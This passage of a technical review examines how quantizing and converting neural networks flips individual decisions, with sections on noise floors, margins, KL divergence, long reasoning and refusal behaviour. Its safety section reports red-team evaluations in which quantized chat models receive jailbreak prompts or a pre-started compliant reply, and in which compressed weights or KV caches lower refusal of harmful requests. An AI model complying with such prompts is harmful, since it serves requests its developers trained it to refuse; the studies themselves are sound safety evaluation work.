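where ρ is the share of questions that one build gets right and the other gets wrong. The factor 2.8 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With ρ = 5% and 1,000 questions, the limit is 2 points. Detecting a one-point loss would take about 3,900 questions.

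### Four converters and five models

Rane converted four image classifiers and one text model, DistilBERT, which labels sentences as positive or negative. The four converters were ONNX Runtime, TensorRT, LiteRT (the successor to TensorFlow Lite) and ExecuTorch, PyTorch's runtime for phones and other small devices. Rane compared each converted model with the original running in PyTorch in FP32 on a CPU. The test inputs were 1,938 sentences and images from 20 ImageNet classes.

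Rane first checked that the test setup itself caused no flips. Rerunning PyTorch, changing the batch size or number of threads, installing a newer version and moving to a GPU with TF32 switched off did not change any decisions.

All 34 strict FP32 conversions also reproduced every decision. There were no flips in 7,854 images, so the true flip rate for similar images is probably below 0.04%. No logit moved by more than 0.0045, so only a decision with a margin of 0.009 or less could have flipped.

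Because TensorRT's default FP32 setting allows TF32, it changed nine of MobileNetV3's decisions and one to five of each other image model's decisions. FP16 builds changed 10 to 26 decisions per image model.

INT8 changed far more decisions. Rane counted accuracy as kept if the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy lay between −1 and +1 percentage points. The last column of the table gives the disagreement between two INT8 builds that differed only in their calibration images.

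| Model | Converter | Flip rate | Accuracy change (points) | Accuracy kept? | Disagreement after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 50 | ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 | Yes | 3.44% |
| ResNet 50 | ExecuTorch | 2.48% | −0.48 | Yes | 1.73% |
| ResNet 50 | LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 | Yes | 1.60% |
| ResNet 50 | TensorRT | 8.11% | −1.86 | No | 6.57% |
| DeiT tiny | LiteRT | 3.65% | −0.06 | Yes | 4.16% |
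| DeiT tiny | ONNX Runtime | 9.73% | −0.80 | No | 11.18% |
| MobileNetV3 | ExecuTorch | 10.19% | −2.57 | No | 9.33% |
| MobileNetV3 | LiteRT | 10.68% | −2.76 | No | 9.63% |
| MobileNetV3 | ONNX Runtime | 26.48% | −13.81 | No | 29.25% |
| MobileNetV3 | TensorRT | 73.07% | −55.35 | No | 76.17% |
| EfficientNet B0 | ExecuTorch | 16.97% | −9.33 | No | 12.55% |
| EfficientNet B0 | LiteRT | 17.44% | −9.60 | No | 12.29% |
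| EfficientNet B0 | ONNX Runtime | 72.93% | −59.69 | No | 67.90% |
| EfficientNet B0 | TensorRT | 98.13% | −84.25 | No | 93.54% |

The four builds that kept their accuracy flipped between 2.4% and 4.1% of decisions. An accuracy check would have passed all of them.

MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, two networks designed for phones, lost accuracy with every converter. The size of the loss depended heavily on the converter. The same EfficientNet weights lost 9 points with ExecuTorch and 84 with TensorRT. An ordinary accuracy check would detect these failures.

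To look for a cause, Rane restored one type of operation at a time to floating point in the ONNX Runtime builds. Restoring any single type repaired at most 61% of the flips on any model, so an engineer can't expect to fix such a build by excluding one kind of layer from quantization.

Settings within one converter can matter as much as the choice of converter. ONNX Runtime's static method, which fixes the scales of intermediate values during calibration, lowered DistilBERT's score by 38 points. Its dynamic method, which calculates those scales while the model runs, lowered the score by 0.9 points and changed 1.75% of decisions.

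Rane ran the phone software on x86 processors, so the same builds could behave differently on a phone's ARM chip. The flip rate would also probably be higher with the full set of 1,000 image classes than with the 20 used, because the full set contains more classes that are easy to confuse.

### Redrawing the calibration sample

The last column of the table matters for anyone who rebuilds a certified model. Rane calibrated each static INT8 build twice, using a different sample of 256 training inputs each time and keeping the weights, converter and settings the same. The two ONNX Runtime builds of ResNet 50 disagreed with each other on 3.44% of images, nearly as many as the 4.07% on which the first build disagreed with FP32. For ResNet 50, recalibration alone restored the FP32 answer on 41% of the images whose answer quantization had changed.

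Much of an INT8 build's flip rate therefore depends on which calibration inputs the engineer used. If a team tests one build, loses the calibration images and makes another by the same recipe, the new build will make different decisions. Rane used two samples per recipe, too few to estimate how widely flip rates vary.

Random sampling may also be a poor way to choose calibration inputs. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) argues that calibration inputs should resemble the inputs on which the model's confidence must be preserved, and that adjusting the confidence scores after quantization is not equivalent.

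### How many decisions change without quantization

A flip rate from a quantization test may include changes that quantization did not cause. The quantized build often runs in a different inference engine from the reference, and it always runs on a newly started server. The two runs may also use different batches or kernels. In Rane's test, these factors had no effect, but language-model servers are less stable.

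*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) measured each factor separately in two of Cloudflare's decision models, Clef-flash (9 billion weights) and Clef (27 billion). These models pick one option from a fixed list, such as the intent behind a customer's message, and write no text. All runs used one type of NVIDIA machine and the same 2,400 decisions, 200 from each of 12 public tasks.

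| What changed | Flips, Clef-flash | Flips, Clef |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, BF16 | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, BF16 | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, FP8 | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, NVFP4 | 20 | 22 |
| Engine, transformers to llama.cpp, BF16 | 6 | 16 |
| Engine, transformers to vLLM, BF16 | 8 | 13 |
| Batch size, 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel for one layer type | 10 | 14 |
| BF16 to Q8_0 (8-bit), llama.cpp | 21 | 25 |
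| BF16 to FP8 (8-bit), vLLM | 51 | 39 |
| BF16 to Q4_K_M (4-bit), llama.cpp | 139 | 84 |
| BF16 to NVFP4 (4-bit), vLLM | 139 | 136 |

Suppose a team reports that a quantized build changed 22 of 2,400 decisions. On llama.cpp, where a restart changed nothing, quantization could account for all 22. But with Clef's NVFP4 build on vLLM, restarting the server with the same settings could also change 22. The team can't tell whether quantization caused the changes without a noise floor, the number of decisions that change after a restart alone.

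A change like the one in the kernel row can easily go unnoticed. The transformers library uses one of three implementations of a certain layer type, depending on which software packages are installed. The version in this study did not report which one it used, so installing an unrelated program could have changed 10 or 14 decisions.

Blagojevich and Sunderland wrote down five predictions before analysing any quantization results, and two of them failed. They had expected FP8 to change no more decisions than a restart of the BF16 server, but for Clef-flash FP8 changed 51 and the restart changed none. They had also expected a change of engine to matter at least as much as 8-bit quantization. It changed fewer decisions on both models, although for Clef the difference (16 against 25) could be chance. Pape and colleagues found much larger engine effects, but these came mostly from faulty default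 settings.

The other three predictions held. Both 4-bit formats changed more decisions than any other factor, the kernel switch changed about as many as a vLLM restart did, and llama.cpp gave bit-identical results after restarting.

The noise floor has to come from the same build and engine as the quantization result. Blagojevich and Sunderland also divide each quantization effect by the largest other effect, which they treat as the floor, and Q8_0 comes out at only 1.05 to 1.14 times that floor. But the floor comes from restarting an NVFP4 build on vLLM, while Q8_0 ran on llama.cpp, where BF16 restarts changed nothing. The ratios therefore greatly understate the evidence for a quantization effect in Q8_0's 21 and 25 flips.

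One restart may not be enough to measure how much decisions vary between runs of the same build. A third run of Clef's NVFP4 build, after another restart, differed from the second on 4 decisions and from the first on 22. The three runs differed from the original BF16 model on 137, 139 and 137 decisions. Restarting therefore changed which decisions flipped but had little effect on the total, so subtracting 22 from 136 would not give the number of flips due to quantization.

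*Chinese Decision* (2026) makes a similar comparison on 307,900 decisions. Converting three models from BF16 to 8 bits changed 0.8% to 1.1% of top answers and moved accuracy by at most 0.018 points. Merging an adapter, a small set of extra weights from fine-tuning, into the model's BF16 weights had already changed 0.45% to 0.68% of top answers, although the merged and unmerged models would be identical in exact arithmetic.

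The 1% figure for 8-bit formats does not hold for very small models. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, simulated quantization of Qwen3 0.6B on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The 8-bit copy changed 5.0% of the answers, while accuracy went from 49.6% to 49.5%. A 6-bit copy differed from the 8-bit one on 15.8% of answers but scored slightly higher, at 49.8%. At 4 bits, half of the answers changed and accuracy fell to 36.8%.

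### Margins as a predictor of flips

Like rounding differences, quantization tends to flip inputs on which the reference model's margin is small. Rane measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen flipped input has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Guessing would give 0.5. On ResNet 50, the AUROC was 0.90 to 0.97, depending on the converter.

Blagojevich and Sunderland found the same pattern on their full set of 31,275 questions. Clef-flash gave its top option a probability below 70% on 16.3% of them. All of the Q8_0 flips, 98% of the FP8 flips and 86% of the NVFP4 flips occurred on these questions.

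Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama proposed in 2026 that quantization shrinks margins in a roughly linear way. As *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) gives their formula, a margin m becomes

m′ ≈ c × m + b,

with c usually below one. According to Blagojevich and Sunderland, the fitted formula predicted flip rates across 16 language models with a median error of 1.0 percentage point.

Shrinking the margin cannot cause a flip by itself. If c is 0.8 and b is 0, a margin of 0.1 becomes 0.08, and the same option still wins. A flip requires a downward shift or random variation around the line. If c is still 0.8 but b is −0.1, a margin of 0.1 becomes −0.02 and the runner-up wins, while a margin of 1 becomes 0.7 and the answer stays the same.

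*Sirius-Tiamat* tested the formula on a small decision model and found that rounding the weights barely shrank the margins. The slope c stayed between 0.95 and 1.01, while b fell from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits and the variation around the line grew. Quantization therefore does not always shrink margins, but the fitted line still predicted flip rates to within 1.3 points.

A simpler model treats quantization as random noise added to the margin. If the noise is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the chance of a flip is 50% for an exact tie, 16% for a margin of σ and 2.3% for a margin of 2σ. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) checked the 50% figure on two quantized language models. When the margin was below 0.1, 47% of token choices flipped in one model and 51% in the other.

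*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) applied the noise model to reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. In all 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of flips had margins below 2σ. The noise model was less accurate for general language models used as judges. For one 4-bit build of Qwen2.5 3B, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did.

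Margins are also poor predictors of which answers a badly damaged build will change, because a build that changes most answers also changes confident ones. The AUROC fell as low as 0.68 on MobileNetV3 and 0.63 on EfficientNet, although Rane had predicted at least 0.85 for every image build.

Since margins come from the reference model, different methods tend to flip the same inputs. The ExecuTorch and LiteRT builds of ResNet 50 flipped the same inputs about 32 times as often as expected by chance. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern in the size of the errors that 3-bit and 4-bit methods make on ordinary text, with an average correlation of 0.82 across 50 pairs of methods. Switching to another quantization method may therefore leave the same inputs at risk.

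### KL divergence and the number of flips

Reports on quantized language models often give a KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) instead of a flip rate. It compares the reference model's probabilities p with the build's probabilities q over all possible answers or next tokens:

KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A simpler measure is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

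TV = ½ × Σ |p − q|

Neither measure tells us whether a particular answer flipped, as two invented cases with two options show.

| Reference model | Build | KL | TV | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52%, 48% | 48%, 52% | 0.003 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 90%, 10% | 80%, 20% | 0.037 | 0.10 | No |

Over many tokens, however, both are related to the flip rate. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured all three quantities for 802 altered copies of 19 language models. The changes included quantization, removal of weights or layers, and random noise.

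The flip rate was close to the total variation. The median ratio between them was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.04 therefore suggests that about 4% of top tokens changed.

For one model on one kind of text, the flip rate grew roughly with the square root of KL, so four times the KL meant about twice as many flips. This is because small changes in the logits move the margin in proportion to their size, while KL grows with the square of their size. The relationship held from 8 bits down to most 4-bit builds but broke down at 2 bits.

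The number of flips for a given average KL also depends on how the KL is spread over the text. For example, two texts of 100 tokens could both have an average KL of 0.01. In the first, every token has a KL of 0.01, so the average square root is 0.1. In the second, one token has a KL of 1 and the others have none, so the average square root is 0.01. If flips were proportional to the square root of the KL at each token, the first text would have about ten times as many expected flips. Felicio found that the factor linking KL to flips varied fourfold across models and texts, mostly for this reason.

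KL is reliable for ranking builds of one model on one text, but less reliable for comparing figures from separate reports. Felicio compared pairs of builds whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When both builds came from the same model and text, KL ranked the wrong one as closer to the original in 0.2% of pairs. Across different models and texts, KL was wrong in 10.8% of pairs and total variation in 1.3%. This fits an earlier result from Dutta and colleagues, who found a rank correlation of 0.981 between KL and flips on MMLU alone.

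Because of the square root, an improvement can also look larger when measured by KL than by flip rate. Compared with ordinary quantization, quantization-aware training reduced KL to 29–57% of its original value, but the flip rate only to 55–77%.

Total variation also has limits. In a later test on three new models, its ratio to the flip rate fell to about 0.91 for one model on programming text. A team that can run both builds should count the flips directly, as Felicio recommends.

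### Are flips on near-ties harmless?

An engineer might argue that these flips don't matter, because the top two answers were nearly tied in the reference model and, if accuracy holds, the new answers are right about as often. In a typical case from Rane's test, ResNet 50 gave "golden retriever" a probability of 14% and "cocker spaniel" 12%, and a LiteRT build reversed the order. Few users would have had good reason to rely on the original answer.

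Dutta and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that accuracy may be enough if the model's real task closely resembles the test, and that flips are only a warning and may not lead to visible harm. Felicio gives an example of why flips alone can't measure damage. Two ways of removing weights from Gemma 3 4B changed nearly the same share of tokens on a maths test, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

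The reply is weaker when individual decisions matter to the people they affect, because correcting one person's decision does not help another person whose decision became wrong. On the full question set, Clef's Q4_K_M build changed 1,000 decisions. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right, a net loss of six correct decisions.

Gains and losses may not balance, even when most flips are near-ties. Clef's NVFP4 build made 762 decisions worse and 560 better, and changed 28 decisions on which the original model was at least 90% confident.

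A speaker-verification system compares a voice with a stored recording and accepts it if the similarity score passes a threshold. *On Low-Bit Quantization Errors in Speaker Verification* (2026) found that a 2-bit version turned a correct decision into an error in 24% of the trials closest to the threshold. These trials include impostors who sound very similar to the real speaker, so an error can let the wrong person in.

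Flips can also affect properties other than accuracy. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantized language models for social bias. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same, and uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. An unchanged average could therefore hide an increase in biased answers to some questions and a decrease in others.

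The evidence that flips predict worse writing is less convincing. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade conversations with Llama 2 70B, and the average score fell from 7.43 for the 16-bit model to 7.02 for a 4-bit build with similar test accuracy. But the 13B model's average rose from 6.52 to 6.81 when quantized by the same method. They attribute such gains to noise in the grading, which could also explain part of the 70B model's drop.

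The reply therefore holds when a certificate covers only average accuracy and the test inputs resemble those in use, but not when the certificate covers individual answers or when errors in close cases are especially costly. In those last two cases, an operator can send low-confidence questions to the original model. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that sending the least certain 17% to 18% of public questions raised agreement to 99.5–99.7%, but on their own operational data they had to send 26% to 30%.

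## Reasoning and safety behaviour of quantized language models

Most of the tests in the previous section were multiple-choice. A quantized model can keep its score on such tests and still change in how well it works through long problems or how reliably it refuses the dangerous requests its developers trained it to refuse.

### The common recipes

The label "4-bit" covers many quantization methods. Weight-only methods store the weights in a few bits and leave the rest of the calculation in 16 bits. Weight-activation methods also round the values that pass between layers, so the chip can multiply low-precision numbers directly. Some methods also compress the KV cache, the stored keys and values, which take up more memory as the text gets longer.

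Recipes also differ in how many weights share a scale. Suppose a channel (the weights that feed one output) has 4,096 weights, one equal to 1.6 and the rest between −0.1 and 0.1. With one scale for the whole channel, the 4-bit levels are about 0.23 apart, so all the small weights round to zero. With a separate scale for each block of 128 weights, all the small weights round to zero only in the block that contains the outlier, and the levels in the other 31 blocks are about 0.014 apart.

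The scales also take up space. If each block of 64 weights has a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset, they add 32/64 = 0.5 bits per weight, so a 4-bit build uses 4.5 bits per weight. Many files also keep sensitive layers in higher precision. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) measured the files of several builds and found that two labelled "3-bit" stored 4.01 and 4.31 bits per weight.

Most users quantize a model after training. The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest value the new number format can represent. Two popular alternatives, AWQ and GPTQ, use calibration inputs. AWQ finds the channels that matter most and rescales them so rounding damages them less. GPTQ chooses rounded values that keep each layer's output close to the original. Quantization-aware training instead simulates the rounding during training so the weights can adapt to it.

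### Long reasoning

In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested seven open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights on maths, science and programming. With the best methods, rounding weights and activations to 8 bits lowered scores by at most about one percentage point. Storing only the weights in 4 bits reduced them by roughly the same amount, with a loss of 1.36 points for the smallest model. They classed 3-bit weights as risky, meaning a loss of three points or more. Scores fell up to four times as much on hard competition problems as on school maths.

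In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) examined what goes wrong in the most compressed models. The table shows their results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on the 500 problems of MATH500.

| Build | Correct | Average length in tokens | Errors | Errors after reaching the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 85.6% | 5,200 | 72 | 19 |
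| 3-bit weights, GPTQ | 71.6% | 6,800 | 142 | 39 |
| 4-bit weights, activations and KV cache | 66.4% | 8,000 | 168 | 64 |
| 3-bit weights, AWQ | 47.0% | 23,400 | 265 | 139 |

The model sampled tokens at random, so the scores would vary between runs. But a score of 85.6% on 500 problems has a standard error of 1.6 points, far less than any of these losses.

The last column counts cases of what Lotfi and colleagues call overthinking, in which the model finds the correct solution, then doubts it, starts another approach and never gives the correct solution as its final answer. Overthinking accounts for 120 of the 193 additional mistakes with AWQ but only 20 of 70 with GPTQ, so it is not always the main reason a low-bit build gets worse.

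Lotfi and colleagues ran the AWQ build and the original model on the same text and compared their next-token probabilities. The differences were largest where the original model was already uncertain, and the tokens with the largest average differences included "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively". Lowering the scores of 50 such tokens shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23% on average across models and tasks, and mostly kept or improved accuracy. Lowering the scores of random tokens had no consistent effect, which supports the idea that the extra hesitation words cause some of the errors. An operator who adopts this fix changes the decoding settings, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

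Larger models lose less accuracy. The 14-billion-weight model from the same family lost an average of 4.0 points with 3-bit AWQ. Liu and colleagues agree that aggressive quantization can lengthen the reasoning, especially in small models. Their abstract seems to contradict this by reporting that quantized models do not write longer outputs, but in the body of the paper they limit that claim to builds with little loss of accuracy.

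All these benchmarks have short questions and long answers. Liu and colleagues found that a 4-bit KV cache was also nearly lossless on them. But none of the benchmarks involves finding a fact in a long document, so they cannot show whether a build still handles long inputs well.

There is less evidence for languages other than English. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) tested safety in English, Korean and Arabic and reports that quantization did more damage in the non-English languages. It also found that methods that calculate scales while the model runs were more stable than those that fix them in advance. A team that tests a quantized model's refusals in English should therefore repeat the test in the other languages its users speak.

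### Agreement from 8 bits to 2 bits

Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, compressed five base models with 1 to 8 billion weights using llama.cpp. They counted the answers that changed between right and wrong, but not those that changed from one wrong answer to another. The table gives the range across the five models on MMLU and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

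| Format | Answers that changed between right and wrong | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 0.3% to 2.0% | −0.3 to +0.8 |
| Q6_K (6-bit) | 0.8% to 3.5% | −0.8 to +0.4 |
| Q4_K (4-bit, some layers higher) | 2.5% to 5.4% | −1.2 to +0.3 |
| Q4_0 (4-bit throughout) | 2.9% to 6.3% | −1.9 to 0 |
| Q2_K (2-bit, some layers higher) | 6.9% to 17.0% | −7.6 to −0.9 |

Restarting llama.cpp changed no decisions in the tests by Blagojevich and Sunderland, so run-to-run variation probably explains little of this.

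On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 44.3% in BF16 and 62.2% at 2 bits. Always answering "true" would also score 62.2%, so the increase does not show that the 2-bit version understood the questions better. Two smaller models answered "true" to every question in every format, so quantization changed none of their answers and their flip rate was zero. A low flip rate is only informative if the original model's answers depend on the questions.

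Qamar and colleagues recommend measuring total variation over the whole vocabulary as well. On MMLU, total variation was four times as large for Llama 3.1 8B in Q4_0 as in Q4_K (0.221 against 0.055), but the share of changed answers was almost the same (2.9% against 2.5%). This is possible because total variation covers every token that could follow the question, and the answers depend only on how the model ranks four options. So the close match Felicio found between total variation and changed next tokens does not hold for multiple-choice answers.

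*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) measures correctness agreement, the share of questions that both the original model and the quantized build answer correctly. The results below are for ARC, a set of school science questions.

| Model | 8-bit (Q8_0) | 4-bit (Q4_K) | 3-bit (Q3_K) | 2-bit (Q2_K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.3% | 57.3% | 55.2% | 50.2% |
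| Vicuna 7B | 51.0% | 50.2% | 50.9% | 47.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.8% | 68.0% | 66.7% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 61.9% | 61.8% | 59.3% |

The paper's highest agreement is 68.2%, for a 6-bit build of Mistral 7B, from which it derives a flip rate of 31.8%. But the 68.2% covers only questions that both versions answered correctly, so the other 31.8% includes questions that both got wrong. The original answered 80.8% correctly and the 6-bit build 71.0%, so 12.6% of questions went from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right. The flip rate is therefore 15.4%, about half the stated figure.

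Even 15.4% is probably too high. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 25% to 26% from the original to the 8-bit build in all four models, but by only 1% to 3% from the 8-bit to the 4-bit builds in the table. Such a uniform jump suggests that the researchers tested the originals with a different set-up. The trend from 8 bits to 2 bits is therefore more reliable than the overall level of agreement.

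### Refusals before and after quantization

A model may refuse a harmful request in one run and answer it in the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts produced both refusals and compliant answers. Comparing one sampled reply per prompt across two runs would therefore show many switches between refusal and compliance, even without quantization.

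Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, avoided this problem by using greedy decoding, which gave the same text on every rerun, and including an 8-bit build as a baseline. For each of 562 harmful requests, one test supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and measured how often the model continued with harmful content. In the other test, the model wrote the whole reply to each of 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a request to get past a model's safeguards.

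The table gives the change in the share of harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points. A language model judged the replies.

| Build | Qwen2.5 3B, reply started for it | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Default 4-bit (MLX software) | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| 4-bit AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | Build failed | −5.2 |
| 4-bit Q4_K_M (llama.cpp) | −1.2 | +2.5 |
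| Random errors of the same size, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Default 4-bit errors with signs reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |

In the first test, the 8-bit builds changed the label of 3% to 10% of prompts, but these changes nearly cancelled out. The two shifts in the default 4-bit row are much larger than the 8-bit ones, and their 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. A third model, Qwen3 4B, had no significant shift in either test.

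The size of the Qwen2.5 effect is uncertain. When Kaya labelled a sample of the replies by hand, the estimated increase was 19.4 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The automatic judge missed many replies that had begun to comply before reaching the length limit.

The Llama build also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests that were phrased like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

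The last two rows help to explain the shifts. Random errors of the same size as the rounding errors had almost no effect on refusals on average, so size alone probably doesn't explain the shifts. Reversing the real rounding errors moved both estimates the other way. Kaya concludes that the particular pattern of rounding errors matters. The evidence is less clear for Llama, because three of the six random builds used shuffled rounding errors and those three averaged −4.8 points, about half the real shift.

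The default builds round each weight to the nearest level without using calibration data, so calibration data cannot explain their shifts. AWQ stores its weights in the same format but had a different effect on Llama. AWQ differs from the default builds in both its method and its use of calibration data, so this comparison cannot show which one caused the different effect.

A check of text quality may miss a change in how often a model complies with jailbreak prompts. When Kaya added only half of the rounding error to Llama, the model's predictions of ordinary replies barely changed, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points.

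Broader audits differ on how much refusals change. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared builds of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. The table shows the largest change in refusal rate, in either direction, for any model.

| Format | Largest change (points) |
|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 2.6 |
| Q4_K_M | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 56.8 |
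| GPTQ, 4-bit | 51.4 |

The changes in refusals under AWQ and GPTQ are about 20 times larger than in the Q8_0 row, which gives a rough baseline for quantization that has little effect. In seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds, refusals counted by keyword fell by at least 12 points while a standard measure of text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved. A team that tested safety only after seeing a drop in quality would have approved these builds.

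Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found much less damage with AWQ. In seven of nine models, jailbreaks succeeded no more often at 4 bits than at 16. The clearest exception was SmolLM3 3B, already the least safe model, where the success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. They considered high sampling temperature a larger risk because it made individual decisions much less stable.

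The two audits used different models and prompts, so both results can be correct. If the particular rounding errors matter, as Kaya argues, results from one AWQ build are also weak evidence about another.

Compressing the KV cache can change whether a model refuses a request, even if the weights stay the same. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven chat models and found no bit width that was safe for all of them. The table shows how often five of the models refused the 320 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark.

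| Model | Original | 8-bit cache | 4-bit cache | 3-bit cache | 2-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 51.9% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.6% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 18.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.5% | 36.2% | 38.4% | 35.9% | 6.6% |

These rates also understate how many responses changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B answered about 23 of the 114 requests it had originally refused and refused about 16 that it had answered, so the total number of refusals fell by only about seven.

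### Bias and truthfulness

Hua and colleagues found that many of a model's answers can change while its bias score stays the same. Ferrara studied longer texts by asking models to continue 160 articles that open with a stereotype. Ferrara counted a continuation as a rebuttal if it challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype, and as an endorsement if it supported the stereotype. Before quantization, 85.6% of Qwen3.6 27B's continuations and 63.4% of Gemma 4 31B's were rebuttals.

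| Build | Measured bits per weight | Change in rebuttals (points) | Change in endorsements (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 8-bit | 8.51 | −1.1 | +1.5 |
| Qwen, "3-bit" | 4.31 | 0.0 | +1.4 |
| Gemma, "3-bit" | 4.01 | +4.4 | −1.5 |
| Qwen, "2-bit" | 2.79 | −24.8 | −0.1 |
| Qwen, lowest | 2.27 | −53.7 | +0.3 |
| Gemma, "2-bit" | 2.22 | −27.6 | +16.9 |

The losses below 3 bits are far larger than the changes at 8 bits, so sampling variation cannot account for them. Instead of rebutting, the two lowest-bit Qwen builds often just repeated the opening of the article, in 26% and 53% of their answers. The Gemma build kept writing and endorsed the stereotype more often, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the table uses labels from Claude, and a second judge, Gemini, found an increase of only 5.0 points.

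Short safety tests can miss damage from quantization. The 2.79-bit Qwen build passed checks of refusals, unnecessary refusals and multiple-choice bias, even though a quarter of its article continuations only repeated the prompt.

Ferrara's second test covered eight languages. Quantization down to 4 bits changed endorsements by less than three points overall in answers given without step-by-step reasoning. Each language had its own questions, so the test cannot show whether quantization harms one language more than another.

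The evidence on truthfulness is weaker than the evidence on refusals. Kadadekar found that truthfulness and text quality rose and fell together across builds of some models but moved in opposite directions in others. The two AI judges agreed on only 73.8% of truthfulness labels, compared with 91.1% of refusal labels, so a small change in a truthfulness score may reflect the choice of judge.

### Which version a safety evaluation covers

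Ferrara writes that developers evaluate their releases at full precision, while many users run quantized versions. Kaya describes the same gap for models on phones and laptops. Neither paper surveys system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, so it is unclear how many developers also test the quantized versions.

A build can meet one safety requirement and fail another. The original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of Kaya's jailbreak prompts, and the default 4-bit build complied with 34.8%. Both would meet a hypothetical limit of 50%, but the 4-bit build also refused more harmless requests, so it could fail a separate limit on unnecessary refusals.

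A system card therefore has to identify the build by more than the model's name or a label such as "4-bit", because the quantization method, the precision of the KV cache and the precision of the arithmetic all matter. The weight file does not determine the arithmetic precision, so Ferrara recorded the software backend for every run. If a card does not state the precision, readers cannot tell which build its safety results describe.

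When a developer releases a model in a low-bit format from the start, the low-bit version is the reference model. One example is Bonsai 27B, which Prism ML trained to work with 1-bit weights, starting from Qwen3.6 27B. Only a small fraction of its 1-bit weights match those produced by rounding Qwen's weights directly, and the parts left in higher precision changed too. Bonsai is therefore a separate model rather than a build of Qwen, and Qwen's safety results do not cover it.

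In Ferrara's article test, Bonsai rebutted stereotypes 28.4 percentage points less often than Qwen and endorsed them 20.4 percentage points more often. Bonsai still refused 98.8% of directly harmful requests. The comparison cannot separate the effects of the 1-bit format and the additional training.

Safety tests of the 1-bit file apply directly to the weights that users download. If an engineer expands those weights to 16 bits for a chip without 1-bit kernels, the 16-bit copy needs its own check. Its weights may have the same values, but Patodiya's experiment with 4-bit weights in a 16-bit file showed that a change of kernels can still alter the text a model generates.

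## What a formal proof says about the program that runs

Formal proofs are attractive for safety-critical networks because they can cover every input in a region, while tests cover only the inputs someone has tried. But a proof is about one version of a network, and in most published work that version calculates with exact real numbers, which deployed programs almost never do.

### What a verifier proves

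Programs called verifiers search for these proofs. They most often check robustness, which means that no change to the input within a chosen limit alters the network's answer. For an image, the claim might be that the label stays the same if each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by at most 0.1. The verifier has to prove that the original label scores higher than every other label for every such change.

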